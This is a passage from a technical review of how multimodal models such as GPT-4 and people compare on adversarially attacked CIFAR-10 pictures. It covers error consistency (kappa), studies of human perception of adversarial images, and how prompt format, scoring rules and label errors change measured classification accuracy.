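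The same reasoning puts GPT-4's accuracy on valid pictures between 39% and 61%. It was 61% if all 1,160 of its correct answers were on valid pictures. GPT-4 could be right on an invalid picture only when all three people were wrong, so at most 423 of its correct answers were on invalid pictures. That leaves at least 737 on valid ones, or 39%. The average person got 83% of the valid pictures right, so GPT-4 was at least 22 points worse, although the rule had tilted the set slightly in favour of both GPT-4 and the people, whose votes counted too.

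It is hard to tell whether GPT-4 and the people were right about the same pictures, because the paper doesn't list their answers for each picture. Given the published totals and the validity rule, GPT-4 and the average person could both have been right on as few as 409 pictures or as many as 1,160. Including the pictures both got wrong, they could have agreed on anywhere from 23% to 80% of the set. Calculating error consistency requires the individual answers, which the team must have had in order to apply the validity rule.

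### Three insiders and a public quiz

Three people are a small sample for a claim about human vision. Testing them on 2,629 pictures gives a precise estimate of how well these three did, but little information about how much other people would differ from them. If the three people's accuracies had a standard deviation of three percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the average accuracy of people in general would extend about seven points either side of their average, or nearly 200 correct answers.

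The three people also had experience with CIFAR-10 and attacks, which probably made them better at the task than newcomers and led them to judge fewer pictures invalid. But they belonged to a group that suspected its benchmark contained pictures nobody could label, and they knew which version of each picture had been attacked. Someone who expects a picture to be impossible to label may give up on it sooner. There is no sign that this happened, but using outsiders who didn't know which pictures had been altered would have removed this doubt.

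Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that having only three participants was a limitation, and they intended their public *Human Perception Robustness Quiz* to help compensate for it. Visitors label 25 pictures, seeing the attacked version of each first, and the site adds their scores to a running average. The quiz includes more people but less than 1% of the pictures, too few to check the figure of 727. Visitors also choose to take part, and before starting they read that attacks can trick people and see an example of a horse changed into a dog.

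Other teams have kept the validity check separate from the models under test. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) had six people label attacked pictures from a ten-class set of larger photographs, with 25 pictures at each level of difficulty. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level, and the paper took this as confirmation that the pictures were still valid. Six people and a few dozen pictures are also a small sample, but the test is easier to interpret because no model took part in the check, so the people's answers can serve as an independent standard for the models.

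A firmer result would require many more people. Fazlija (2025) presents SCOOTER, a framework for testing whether people notice that a picture has been altered, with guidelines on how many participants such a study needs. The study had 346 participants and also tried GPT-4o, a successor to the model in the Livermore study, as a substitute for people. GPT-4o reliably detected the altered pictures from only four of the six attacks. Spotting an alteration is a different task from naming an object, so this result is not direct evidence about GPT-4's votes, but it suggests that how well a model can substitute for people can depend on the attack.

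### Abstaining when two models disagree

The Livermore team decided whether a picture was fair by comparing its judges' answers with the correct label. A deployed classifier doesn't have that label, but it can still use a second model as a warning. *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence of this kind called Multi-Shield, in which the second model is CLIP rather than a chat model like GPT-4.

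Multi-Shield first labels the picture with an ordinary classifier. CLIP then compares the picture with a short caption for every class, such as "Picture of a dog", and selects the closest match. Multi-Shield returns the label if the two models agree and abstains if they differ. An attack on the classifier alone often leaves CLIP's label unchanged, so the disagreement reveals the attack.

Villani and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255. They counted an abstention as an error on a clean picture but as a success on an attacked one, because there the aim is to avoid a wrong label. The results for two of their six networks show how much this matters:

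| | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack, without Multi-Shield | 0.0% | 66.8% |
| Successes with Multi-Shield, attack on the classifier only | 91.8% | 93.3% |
| Abstentions among those successes | 91.8% | 27.2% |
| Successes when the attacker targets both models | 20.4% | 69.6% |

In the second row, Multi-Shield with the ordinary network avoided wrong answers on 91.8% of the attacked pictures by abstaining, and it labelled none correctly. Its accuracy on clean pictures fell by only about two percentage points.

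Most of the benefit disappears once the attacker knows about the defence and looks for a change that makes both models choose the same wrong class. For the five adversarially trained networks, the average gain over no defence then falls to 3.3 points.

GPT-4 could in principle replace CLIP. The network was wrong on all 2,629 Livermore pictures, so each of GPT-4's 1,160 correct answers would have triggered an abstention. So would each wrong answer that differed from the network's, but the paper doesn't report how many there were. Deceptive pictures would be the hardest for such a system. If GPT-4 also labels the altered horse a dog, as most of the people did, the two models agree and the system returns the wrong label instead of abstaining.

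## Measuring whether models and people make the same errors

Comparing a model with people involves three separate questions: whether they are equally accurate, whether they fail on the same images, and whether they choose the same wrong class when both fail. For instance, if GPT-4 and a person mislabel the same 40 images of horses, both may have answered "dog" every time, or one may have answered "dog" where the other answered "frog".

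### Error consistency

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) measures error consistency by adapting Cohen's kappa, a statistic that researchers in psychology and medicine use to check how well two raters agree. The adapted measure depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of the two classifiers. If their errors have nothing to do with each other, both will be right on a share p₁p₂ of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The agreement expected by chance is the sum:

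$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of images on which both were in fact right or both wrong. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A kappa of 1 means the two fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. A negative value means each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

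Geirhos and his co-authors used kappa to compare people with sixteen networks that only classify pictures. In one test, ten people labelled 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Kappa averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. Between two networks of quite different design, it was 0.711. The networks shared many errors with each other but few with people.

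None of these images had been altered by an adversarial attack. According to the paper, a high kappa is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two classifiers work the same way, since different methods can fail on the same hard images.

### A worked example with the Livermore accuracies

Calculating the real kappa for GPT-4 and the people would take the unpublished answers for each picture, but the published accuracies are enough for a hypothetical example. With 63.7% for the average person and 44.1% for GPT-4, the agreement expected by chance is

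$$0.637 \times 0.441 + 0.363 \times 0.559 \approx 0.484$$

Now suppose that GPT-4 and a person with average accuracy were both right or both wrong on 65% of the pictures. The 65% is invented. The counts would look like this, with the numbers expected by chance in brackets:

| | GPT-4 right | GPT-4 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 958 (739) | 717 (936) |
| Person wrong | 202 (421) | 752 (533) |

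Kappa would then be

$$\kappa = \frac{0.65 - 0.484}{1 - 0.484} \approx 0.32$$

GPT-4 and the person agreed on 65% of the pictures, but they would have agreed on nearly half of them even if their errors were unrelated.

Kappa could not have reached 1 here because the person was right on 515 more pictures than GPT-4. The two must therefore disagree on at least 515 pictures, or 19.6%, which limits the observed agreement to 80.4% and kappa to about 0.62. A kappa of 0.32 would be roughly half of that maximum. Differences in accuracy also limit kappa in comparisons between people and weaker networks. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low values in Geirhos's study at least partly to large differences in accuracy.

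The published results are consistent with anywhere from 23% to 80% agreement between GPT-4 and the people, which corresponds to a kappa between about −0.49 and 0.62. They therefore don't even show whether GPT-4 and the people tended to fail on the same pictures.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more intuitive way to read kappa. In their model, one classifier copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some share of the images and answers independently on the rest. Kappa equals the share copied when the two classifiers are equally accurate, and also depends on the gap in accuracy when they are not. With the Livermore accuracies, a kappa of 0.32 corresponds to GPT-4 copying the person's result on about 36% of the images.

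### Ruined pictures can raise kappa

A high kappa doesn't necessarily mean that a model and a person recognize images in similar ways, because some pictures may be impossible for everyone. Suppose a set has 700 clear pictures and 300 ruined ones. A model and a person each label 80% of the clear pictures and 10% of the ruined ones correctly, and within each group their errors are unrelated. Both have an accuracy of 59%, so chance agreement is about 52%. But they are both right or both wrong on 72% of the pictures, because they usually both fail on the ruined ones. Kappa is therefore 0.43, even though their errors are similar only in that both do badly on ruined pictures.

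This matters for the Livermore pictures, many of which the people could not label. A researcher with the individual answers could also calculate kappa on the clean versions, or separately for pictures of similar difficulty, and could compare GPT-4's agreement with each person to the three people's agreement with one another. If the two levels of agreement were about equal, GPT-4's failures would be hard to tell apart from a person's by this measure.

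### How many images kappa needs

Researchers often reported kappa without a margin of error. Klein and his co-authors calculate one by bootstrapping. They draw images at random from their set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, and then recalculate kappa. They repeat this many times and use the middle 95% of the results as the margin of error.

The resulting intervals are wide. In their simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was about 0.2 wide at 400 images, roughly the difference an influential 2021 study found between people and machines. They recommend testing each classifier on at least 1,000 images. They also recommend an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%, because kappa becomes unstable when there are few errors to compare.

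They then re-examined that 2021 study, in which people and 52 networks labelled distorted photographs. Its main conclusion held up, since people agreed more with each other than with the networks. The ranking of the networks was much less certain, because each network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a public ranking that uses the same human data, any of several models could have been second.

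The 2,629 Livermore pictures are more than enough by this standard. For the hypothetical kappa of 0.32, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.29 to 0.36. This interval accounts only for variation in the choice of pictures, and another person could easily give a different kappa.

### Agreement on the wrong class

Kappa does not depend on which wrong class either classifier chose, a limitation that *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out. If GPT-4 calls an altered picture of a horse a truck and a person calls it a dog, their answers count as an agreement because both were wrong.

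To measure agreement on the wrong class, a researcher would count how often the two labels match among the pictures that both got wrong. The hypothetical table above has 752 such pictures. If both chose at random among the nine wrong classes, their labels would match on about 84 of those pictures.

That baseline is too low in practice, because some mistakes are much more common than others. Suppose that when a model and a person both mislabel a cat, each answers "dog" 60% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other eight wrong classes. Their answers will match 38% of the time even if their choices are unrelated. A fair baseline therefore has to account for how often each classifier gives each wrong label. Klein and colleagues mention a 2025 variant of kappa that compares the labels themselves, so it counts matching wrong answers as well as matching right ones.

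### People guessing the machine's label

One way to study a network's wrong labels is to show people a misclassified image and ask them to guess which label the network gave it. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, did this in eight experiments with 1,800 people recruited online. Most used "fooling" images, which are patterns or noise that a network confidently labels as an object. Three used altered versions of recognisable things: handwritten digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with a misleading surface texture.

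In Zhou and Firestone's first experiment, people saw one of 48 fooling images with two labels, the network's and one taken at random from another image. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. When all 48 labels were on the screen, 88% of people still matched the network more often than chance. The result was much the same when people were asked "What is this?" instead of being asked to guess the network's label. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and networks must rely on some of the same image features.

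The 88% is the share of people who matched the network's labels more often than chance. With 48 labels, a person needed only two matches in 48 images to count. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found that the average person matched the network on about 10% of the images. Chance was about 2%, so there was a real effect, but nobody matched the network on even half of the images. They also calculated that people choosing at random would have scored 45% by the original method.

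Dujmović and his co-authors then ran new experiments to find out what the remaining agreement depended on. In one of them, people chose among four labels for each of ten fooling images:

| Labels offered with the network's own | People who chose the network's label | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three at random from the original 48 | 49.8% | 25% |
| Three that also fitted the image's visible features | 28.5% | 25% |

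One image, for example, contained a bright orange curve that the network classified as a volcano with more than 99% confidence, choosing from all 1,000 of its classes. People could pick "volcano" fairly easily when the alternatives were unrelated to orange curves. When the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", the image gave them little basis for choosing. This suggests that people mostly ruled out the labels that didn't fit and guessed among the rest.

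Agreement between people and networks also depended on the choice of images. People matched the networks' labels only at chance level on noise-like images that the researchers had made to fool two networks. In another set, at least nine of ten networks agreed on each image's label, but people chose that label slightly less often than chance when the alternatives also resembled the image.

I find the reply convincing on how much agreement there was, but neither paper establishes whether the same is true for pictures like Livermore's. A fooling image has no correct class, whereas an attacked CIFAR-10 image of a horse had one before the attack. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could guess the network's label for a photograph with tiny changes to every pixel. Livermore's attack was of this general kind but made larger changes.

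### People labelling attacked photographs

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested people directly on adversarial photographs. Their 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of a black-and-white pattern that cut short their processing of the image. They then had about two seconds to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

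The team computed each attack on ten networks at once, after adding a layer that imitated the blur of human peripheral vision. The attack changed colour values by up to 32/255, four times the Livermore limit. The changes were visible, but the team judged that someone with unlimited time would still see the original object.

Any visible noise might cause errors in a picture shown so briefly, so as a control, the team turned the computed change upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept the amount and general look of the noise, but the noise no longer matched the picture and hardly affected the networks. People made more errors with the real attack than with the upside-down change. In a later paper, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported a difference of four to nine percentage points.

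Another condition tested whether people favour the same wrong class as networks. For example, people saw a picture of an aeroplane, altered to make networks answer "dog", and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". Since both answers were wrong, blurring or hiding the aeroplane would not favour either one. People chose the class the attack targeted more often than chance in all three groups of pictures. This is better evidence that people and networks respond alike than a rise in errors would be, although people had to choose between two wrong answers.

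The time limit made these effects easier to detect. With a long look, people label nearly every clean photograph correctly, and a weak misleading signal rarely changes their answers. With a very short look, they make errors even on clean photographs, so the same signal can change some answers. Elsayed and his co-authors suggest that a short look also leaves the brain less time to use feedback between its visual areas. The networks they attacked have no such feedback.

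Some of the effect remains without the time limit. Veerabadran and his co-authors showed people two nearly identical versions of a photograph for as long as they liked and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, even if neither looked much like one. The changes were between 2/255 and 16/255, and each of the three experiments had nearly 400 participants. People favoured the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat" by roughly three to seven percentage points on average. This shows a small influence on perception, but it doesn't mean people would mislabel either picture.

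### Attacks computed on robust networks

Adversarial images can affect people far more when the attacked network is robust. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, computed attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on adversarially trained versions of it. They showed 119 people online the resulting images, each for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to choose from nine animal classes.

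They limited the total change to a picture rather than the change to each colour value. They measured the total as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. Their main limit was 30, while two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. For pictures of the size they used, a total of 30 means a typical change of about 20/255 per value. Random changes of that size hardly affect what people see.

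Changes computed on the ordinary network hardly affected people either. With changes of the same size computed on a robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so these results don't depend on a very brief glimpse, though Elsayed's may have.

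A likely explanation is that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to faint patterns that help predict the label but mean nothing to people. An ordinary network can rely on these patterns, so an attack needs to change only them. To fool an adversarially trained network, the attack has to change larger features that people also use, such as the outline of a head or the pattern of fur.

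This fits the Livermore result that some attacked horses looked like dogs to people, since the team had computed its attack on a very robust network. But the 90% figure doesn't apply to Livermore's images, because Gaziv's changes were more than twice as large per colour value and the photographs were much bigger. Changes computed on networks trained against a limit on each colour value, as Livermore's was, were also significantly less effective at steering people towards a chosen class.

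People still differed from the robust networks: they needed image changes about twice as large as a separately trained copy of the network did to reach the same error rate. The study measured how often answers changed and what they changed to, but it did not report kappa between people and networks on individual pictures.

### Multimodal models on other difficult images

The networks in these experiments only classify images. Several studies have since compared multimodal models with people, but they used distorted photographs, charts and visual puzzles rather than adversarial images.

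*LAION-C*, a set of photographs with six artificial distortions, is the closest in design to Geirhos's work. One distortion replaces small tiles of the photograph with other pictures, and another covers it with geometric shapes. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) had 19 people label these images in a laboratory, for a total of 11,400 answers. They tested 58 vision models on the set and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on part of it. The best models matched or beat the best people on accuracy, but the images were difficult for GPT-4o and Gemini.

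Models and people can be equally accurate but fail on different images, so Li and his co-authors used error consistency to examine whether they fail on the same ones. Each person gave about 600 answers, fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and his co-authors recommend. Klein and his co-authors also list an earlier version of Li's study among those that gave no confidence intervals for kappa.

*Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) gave people and several models six tests of chart reading and checked whether they made errors on the same questions. The models included GPT-4V, the vision version of GPT-4 that the Livermore team used. When unusable answers counted, GPT-4V's error pattern was the closest to people's on every test. On the questions that the models answered validly, all of them still agreed with people far less than people agreed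 with each other. Reading a value off a chart is very different from recognising an object in a blurry picture, so this is only weak evidence about adversarial images.

On some visual tasks, models and people differ so much in accuracy that kappa would be little help in comparing their errors. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine scattered visual cues into one object. GPT-5.5 solved 18.33% of a set of 60 items, compared with 66.67% for the two people given the same set. At those accuracies, kappa could not exceed about 0.20 even if GPT-5.5 solved only items that people also solved. On one family of tasks in the benchmark, however, the best model outscored people, 88.24% to 71.43%.

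*DistortBench* (2026) compares which image distortions people and models can identify. Three people named the type of distortion in 256 images. By majority vote, they recognised 83.3% of the images that heavy noise removal had made too smooth, while the models averaged 26.2%. People were much worse at identifying white noise, at 37.5%. These results are only weak evidence about errors in labelling objects, because someone can recognise a frog without being able to name the distortion in the image.

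### Shape and texture

Cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin, offer another way to compare models with people. Answering "cat" follows the shape, while answering "elephant" follows the texture. Shape bias is the share of answers that follow the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports a shape bias of about 96% for adults and typically between 20% and 40% for conventional networks.

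Lu and colleagues tried to close this gap by training networks on pictures that imitated how human sight develops. The pictures began blurred, with weak colour and contrast, and gradually became clearer. In one set of experiments, this raised shape bias from 34% to as much as 90%.

They also tested GPT-4o on scenes that contained a hidden shape, such as a landscape whose parts together formed the outline of an object. Even when the prompt told it to look for the shape, GPT-4o identified it in only 15.17% of the pictures. Gemini 2.0 Flash identified it in 21.24%, and the most shape-oriented of the team's own networks did so in 36.21%. The paper describes the task as effortless for people but gives no human score alongside these figures.

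The study tested adversarial attacks only on the team's own networks and the conventional networks used for comparison. Under the strongest PGD attack reported, the new training raised accuracy from 11% to 39%. This suggests that training networks to use shape can also make them more robust. The result doesn't show how GPT-4o would perform on attacked images, or whether its errors on them would resemble a person's.

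A multimodal model's preference for shape or texture also depends on the prompt. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) prompted models to identify either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images. The wording shifted their answers in the requested direction with little change in accuracy. Prompting for shape often gave results similar to a neutral prompt, while prompting for texture changed the results more.

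If the same holds for attacked images, a new prompt could change which images a model gets wrong, or which wrong classes it chooses, without changing its accuracy. A researcher who compared only accuracies would miss either change. Calculating kappa between the model and people separately for each prompt could reveal the first, and counting how often they choose the same wrong label could reveal the second.

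## How prompt and scoring choices change accuracy on unaltered images

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o correctly identified 99.6% of 625 ordinary, unaltered photographs when each question offered four possible answers. When the prompt listed 1,000 possible answers, it identified 74.7%. The photographs were the same in both tests, so the 25-point difference comes entirely from how the researchers asked the question.

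### GPT-4's scores on ordinary pictures

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *GPT4Vis*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested gpt-4-vision-preview, the version the Livermore team also used, on 16 collections of images, videos and 3D shapes. They prompted the model to act as a classification expert and rank the five classes that fitted best. Its first choice was right for 63.1% of ImageNet pictures, 90.8% of cat and dog pictures sorted by breed, and 46.8% of small satellite images.

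Later tests gave different figures. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) measured 60.6% accuracy on ImageNet for GPT-4 Turbo in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) measured 77.2% for GPT-4o in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*. These figures are a poor measure of progress because the teams used different methods. Wu's team left out replies that weren't on the list, while Zhang's counted a reply as correct if it contained the right class name anywhere. Ramachandran's team tried several prompts on a small set of pictures and kept the best prompt.

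*Reflexive Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2024) reported 95.38% accuracy for GPT-4o on a sample of 2,250 unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. The prompt offered the ten classes plus "none of these classes" and asked for a confidence score for each. The accuracy figure covers only valid replies, meaning those that followed the instructions. Across the whole experiment, which also included digits, textures and other pictures from outside CIFAR-10, only 66.42% of GPT-4o's replies were valid. The paper doesn't give the share for the CIFAR-10 pictures alone. If it was 90%, and every invalid reply counted as an error, the accuracy would be about 86%.

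Leaving out invalid replies can also make the test easier. In a similar experiment with ImageNet pictures, Kim and colleagues found that OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, scored 88.08% on the pictures for which GPT-4o had given valid replies and 87.41% on the full set. The pictures left out of GPT-4o's score were therefore slightly harder on average.

### Free answers, short lists and full lists

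Kisel and colleagues compared the main question formats on five multimodal models. They used 31,250 ImageNet pictures from 625 classes, leaving out most wild animals because only experts can label them reliably. In the free-answer format, they asked the model for the most specific label that fitted the main object, such as "golden retriever puppy". They then used a text encoder, which turns words into lists of numbers, to match the reply to the closest of the 1,000 class names. In the full-list format, they included all 1,000 names in the prompt and told the model to return one.

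Giving a model the full list of class names can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on the model. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 70.9% when it answered freely to 75.4% with the list. The accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, fell from 62.0% to 43.4%, partly because more than a quarter of its replies weren't on the list.

The short-list format offered four options, one of them correct. GPT-4o's 99.6% accuracy came from a version with random wrong options, so a picture of a laptop might come with "volcano", "goldfish" and "pizza". When the researchers instead chose classes that a specialised network often confused with the right one, accuracy fell to 90.7%. Wrong options with similar names lowered it less, to 95.9%. For example, the names closest to "lens cap" were "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", none of which looks much like a lens cap.

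The number of options also affects accuracy. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting MLLMs* that the accuracy of Qwen2-VL, another open model, fell from 99.5% with four options to 97.4% with 26. LLaVA-1.5, an older model, dropped much further in Zhang and colleagues' tests, from 94.3% with two options to 46.6% with 100.

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a high score on it is weak evidence of how well the same model would do with hundreds.

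### Replies outside the list

Even when told to choose from the list, GPT-4o gave an answer that was not on it for 5.3% of the pictures. Kisel and colleagues found that about 35% of these answers were parts of a listed name, 6% were abstentions such as "I don't know", 3% matched an older set of ImageNet class names, and the rest had no such simple explanation.

An experimenter can count these off-list replies as errors, match each one to the nearest listed name, or leave them out. Kisel's team measured accuracy under the first two options. The last column below shows accuracy under the third, calculated from their figures by dividing the number of correct answers by the number of on-list replies.

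| Model | Free answer | Full list, off-list replies count as errors | Full list, off-list replies matched to nearest name | Full list, off-list replies left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 63.9% | 66.7% | 71.4% |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.2% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 43.4% | 52.7% | 59.3% |

GPT-4o comes first in every column, but the order of the others changes. InternVL3.5 is second if off-list replies count as errors and last if the models answer freely. With the full list, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the same replies varies by 16 points depending on the scoring rule.

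GPT-4o's free answers scored from 63.9% to 70.9%, depending on which text encoder the researchers used to match the answers to class names and whether they first put the class names into short phrases.

Matching by exact words can lower measured accuracy much more. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo photographs of cars whose labels include the make, model and year. Its reply contained the full label for 0.1% of the pictures without a list of labels and 58.2% with one, so the model could evidently tell many of the cars apart. Accepting synonyms made less difference on ImageNet, where it raised accuracy without a list from 48.5% to 51.1%.

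### The same ten replies under different rules

The size of these effects is easier to see in a small invented example. Suppose a model gives these replies to ten CIFAR-10 pictures:

| Correct class | Reply | Exact match | Reply contains the class name | Synonyms also accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | right | right | right |
| dog | dog | right | right | right |
| deer | deer | right | right | right |
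| truck | truck | right | right | right |
| bird | a bird or an airplane | wrong | right | right |
| ship | boat | wrong | wrong | right |
| automobile | car | wrong | wrong | right |
| cat | kitten | wrong | wrong | right |
| horse | dog | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| frog | I can't tell | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Accuracy** | | **40%** | **50%** | **80%** |

Leaving out the refusal as well would raise the last figure to 89% (eight out of nine). A stricter researcher might keep only replies that exactly match one of the ten class names. That would leave five replies, four of them right, so accuracy would be 80% again, but measured on only half the pictures.

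The best scoring rule depends on the purpose. Accepting "kitten" makes sense for testing whether the model recognised the animal, while exact matching makes more sense for software that can only handle ten fixed labels. Searching for the class name is convenient, but it gives credit for hedged answers, and a program that doesn't check for whole words might find "cat" in "caterpillar". Researchers should choose the rule before looking at the results and report how many replies were refusals or off the list, so that readers can recalculate the accuracy.

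### Errors in the reference labels

Accuracy also depends on whether the dataset's labels are correct. Kisel and colleagues had trained annotators relabel all 31,250 pictures and list every ImageNet class that appeared in each. The annotators found more than one class in about 38% of the pictures and none in another 4%. In 9.5%, they found at least one class but not the one in the original label.

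With the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while that of EVA-02, the best specialised network in the study, barely changed, from 90.1% to 90.0%. The gap between them shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. A likely reason is that EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet's own labels and had learned some of their patterns, including their mistakes.

Scoring was also more generous with the new labels. A reply counted as correct if it matched any of a picture's labels, and any reply counted as correct if the picture had no valid label. These rules may explain part of GPT-4o's gain, but they also applied to EVA-02, so they don't explain why only GPT-4o improved.

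The corrections narrowed the gap, but the five multimodal models kept the bottom five places among the 13 models compared. The order was very different on the 1,894 pictures for which the annotators had replaced the original label with a single different one. InternVL3.5 came first with 39.0%, GPT-4o second with 38.3%, and EVA-02 twelfth with 26.8%.

Even the new labels are uncertain. The annotators had seen suggestions from several models while they worked. In a second round, they reviewed these 1,894 pictures with GPT-4o's answer among the anonymous suggestions, and their changes to the labels raised GPT-4o's accuracy on them from 34% to 55%. Some of that rise may have occurred because GPT-4o's suggestions influenced the annotators, not because the labels improved.

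Label errors could matter more in a set like Livermore's, where pictures were chosen because another network's answers didn't match their labels. If 50 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test labels were wrong and the network named the true object in all 50, those pictures would make up 0.5% of the full test but 1.9% of Livermore's 2,629 pictures, and a model that recognised the objects would be marked wrong on them.

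### Class names, wording and order

A class name can be misleading even when the prompt lists it correctly. ImageNet has a class called "black-footed ferret", an endangered wild species, but almost all of its pictures show domestic ferrets. Kisel and colleagues renamed the class. They also had an expert correct the labels on 159 pictures of ferrets, weasels and their relatives, and GPT-4o's accuracy was 84.3% against the corrected labels, up from 64.2% against the originals. The team treated some other classes, such as "notebook computer" and "laptop", as interchangeable because they overlap so much. The Livermore prompt's notes on automobiles and trucks dealt with a similar problem.

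Accuracy fell when the prompt numbered the classes and asked for a number instead of a name. GPT-4o's accuracy on 625 images fell from 74.2% to 70.2%. LLaVA-OneVision's fell from 42.6% to 7.7%, probably because it had trouble finding the right number in a long list.

Small changes in wording usually matter less. Zhang and colleagues asked two older open models the same question in three ways, for example "What type of object is in this photo?" and "Identify the object in this image." On ImageNet, each model's accuracy varied by little more than three points, but on a flower dataset, one model's accuracy ranged from 27.0% to 38.8%. They concluded that wording has a limited effect, which fits their ImageNet results better than their flower results.

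The order of the class list made little difference to GPT-4 Turbo on ImageNet, where it scored 61.2% with a fixed order and 60.6% with a random one. On another set of everyday objects, it scored higher with the random order (94.2%) than with the fixed one (91.2%). The accuracy of BLIP-2, an older open model, fell from 53.8% to 22.3% on that set when the order was random. Kim and colleagues found that InternVL2-26B did better when the group containing the correct class came first. A fixed order may therefore favour some classes, and shuffling the list for each picture spreads that advantage evenly.

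### Several pictures per request

Sending several pictures in one request saves money but can change the model's answers. Wu and colleagues first tested GPT-4 with vision in batches because OpenAI limited them to 100 requests a day, and later retested it one picture at a time. Accuracy on aircraft types rose from 36.0% to 56.6%, and on ImageNet from 58.5% to 63.1%. In the batches, the model had sometimes skipped a picture or given one picture's answer for another. The two tests were months apart, so changes to the model may also have contributed.

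Newer models handle several pictures per request better. In Kisel and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 73.9% with one picture per request and 74.2% with ten. But when all ten pictures came from the same class, its accuracy rose to 86.0%, compared with 75.8% for mixed batches. It tended to give every picture in a batch the same label, so recognising a few was enough to get the rest right.

File names can also reveal the answer. Wu's team found that GPT-4 with vision scored 98% on a set of texture images when the request included file names such as "banded_0060.jpg", but 57% when the names were anonymous. A CIFAR-10 file called "horse_attacked.png" could reveal the label in the same way and make the attack look harmless.

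### Temperature and image size

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make GPT-4o fully repeatable. Kisel and colleagues ran the same 625 pictures 31 times at this setting and got an average accuracy of 74.69%, with a 95% interval of ±0.19 points. If that interval is for the average, a single run typically differed from it by about half a point, or three pictures. The open models they tested gave identical answers every time. A one-point difference between two prompts on a few hundred pictures could therefore come from variation between GPT-4o's runs.

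There is less evidence on image size. Wu and colleagues suggested that low resolution might explain GPT-4's poor result on the satellite images, which were 64 pixels across. But GPT-4o was 95.38% accurate on CIFAR-10 images, which are half that width, when it gave a valid reply, so small images don't rule out high accuracy. Small images may still cause more refusals or badly formatted replies. In Kim's experiments, GPT-4o gave valid replies to 85.5% of ImageNet requests but only 66.4% of CIFAR-10 requests. The two sets also differed in content, so size may not be the cause.

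*Plant Disease Detection through Multimodal Large Language Models and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compared image sizes more directly. GPT-4o identified diseases in 56.9% of leaf pictures at 256 pixels and 51.9% at 150 pixels. Both percentages are consistent with a test set of only 160 pictures, so the difference could be eight pictures and may be due to chance.

Shrinking a photograph removes detail. CIFAR-10 pictures usually need enlarging instead, which adds no information, but some enlarging methods blend neighbouring pixels and might weaken a precisely computed attack. The choice of method could therefore affect accuracy on attacked pictures even if it made no difference on clean ones.

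### Measuring the fall caused by an attack

A researcher who wants to know how much an attack lowers accuracy has to keep all these choices the same for the clean and attacked versions. Write A(p, s) for the accuracy with prompt p and scoring rule s. If the clean test used p and s but the attacked test used a different prompt p′ and rule s′, the apparent fall has two parts:

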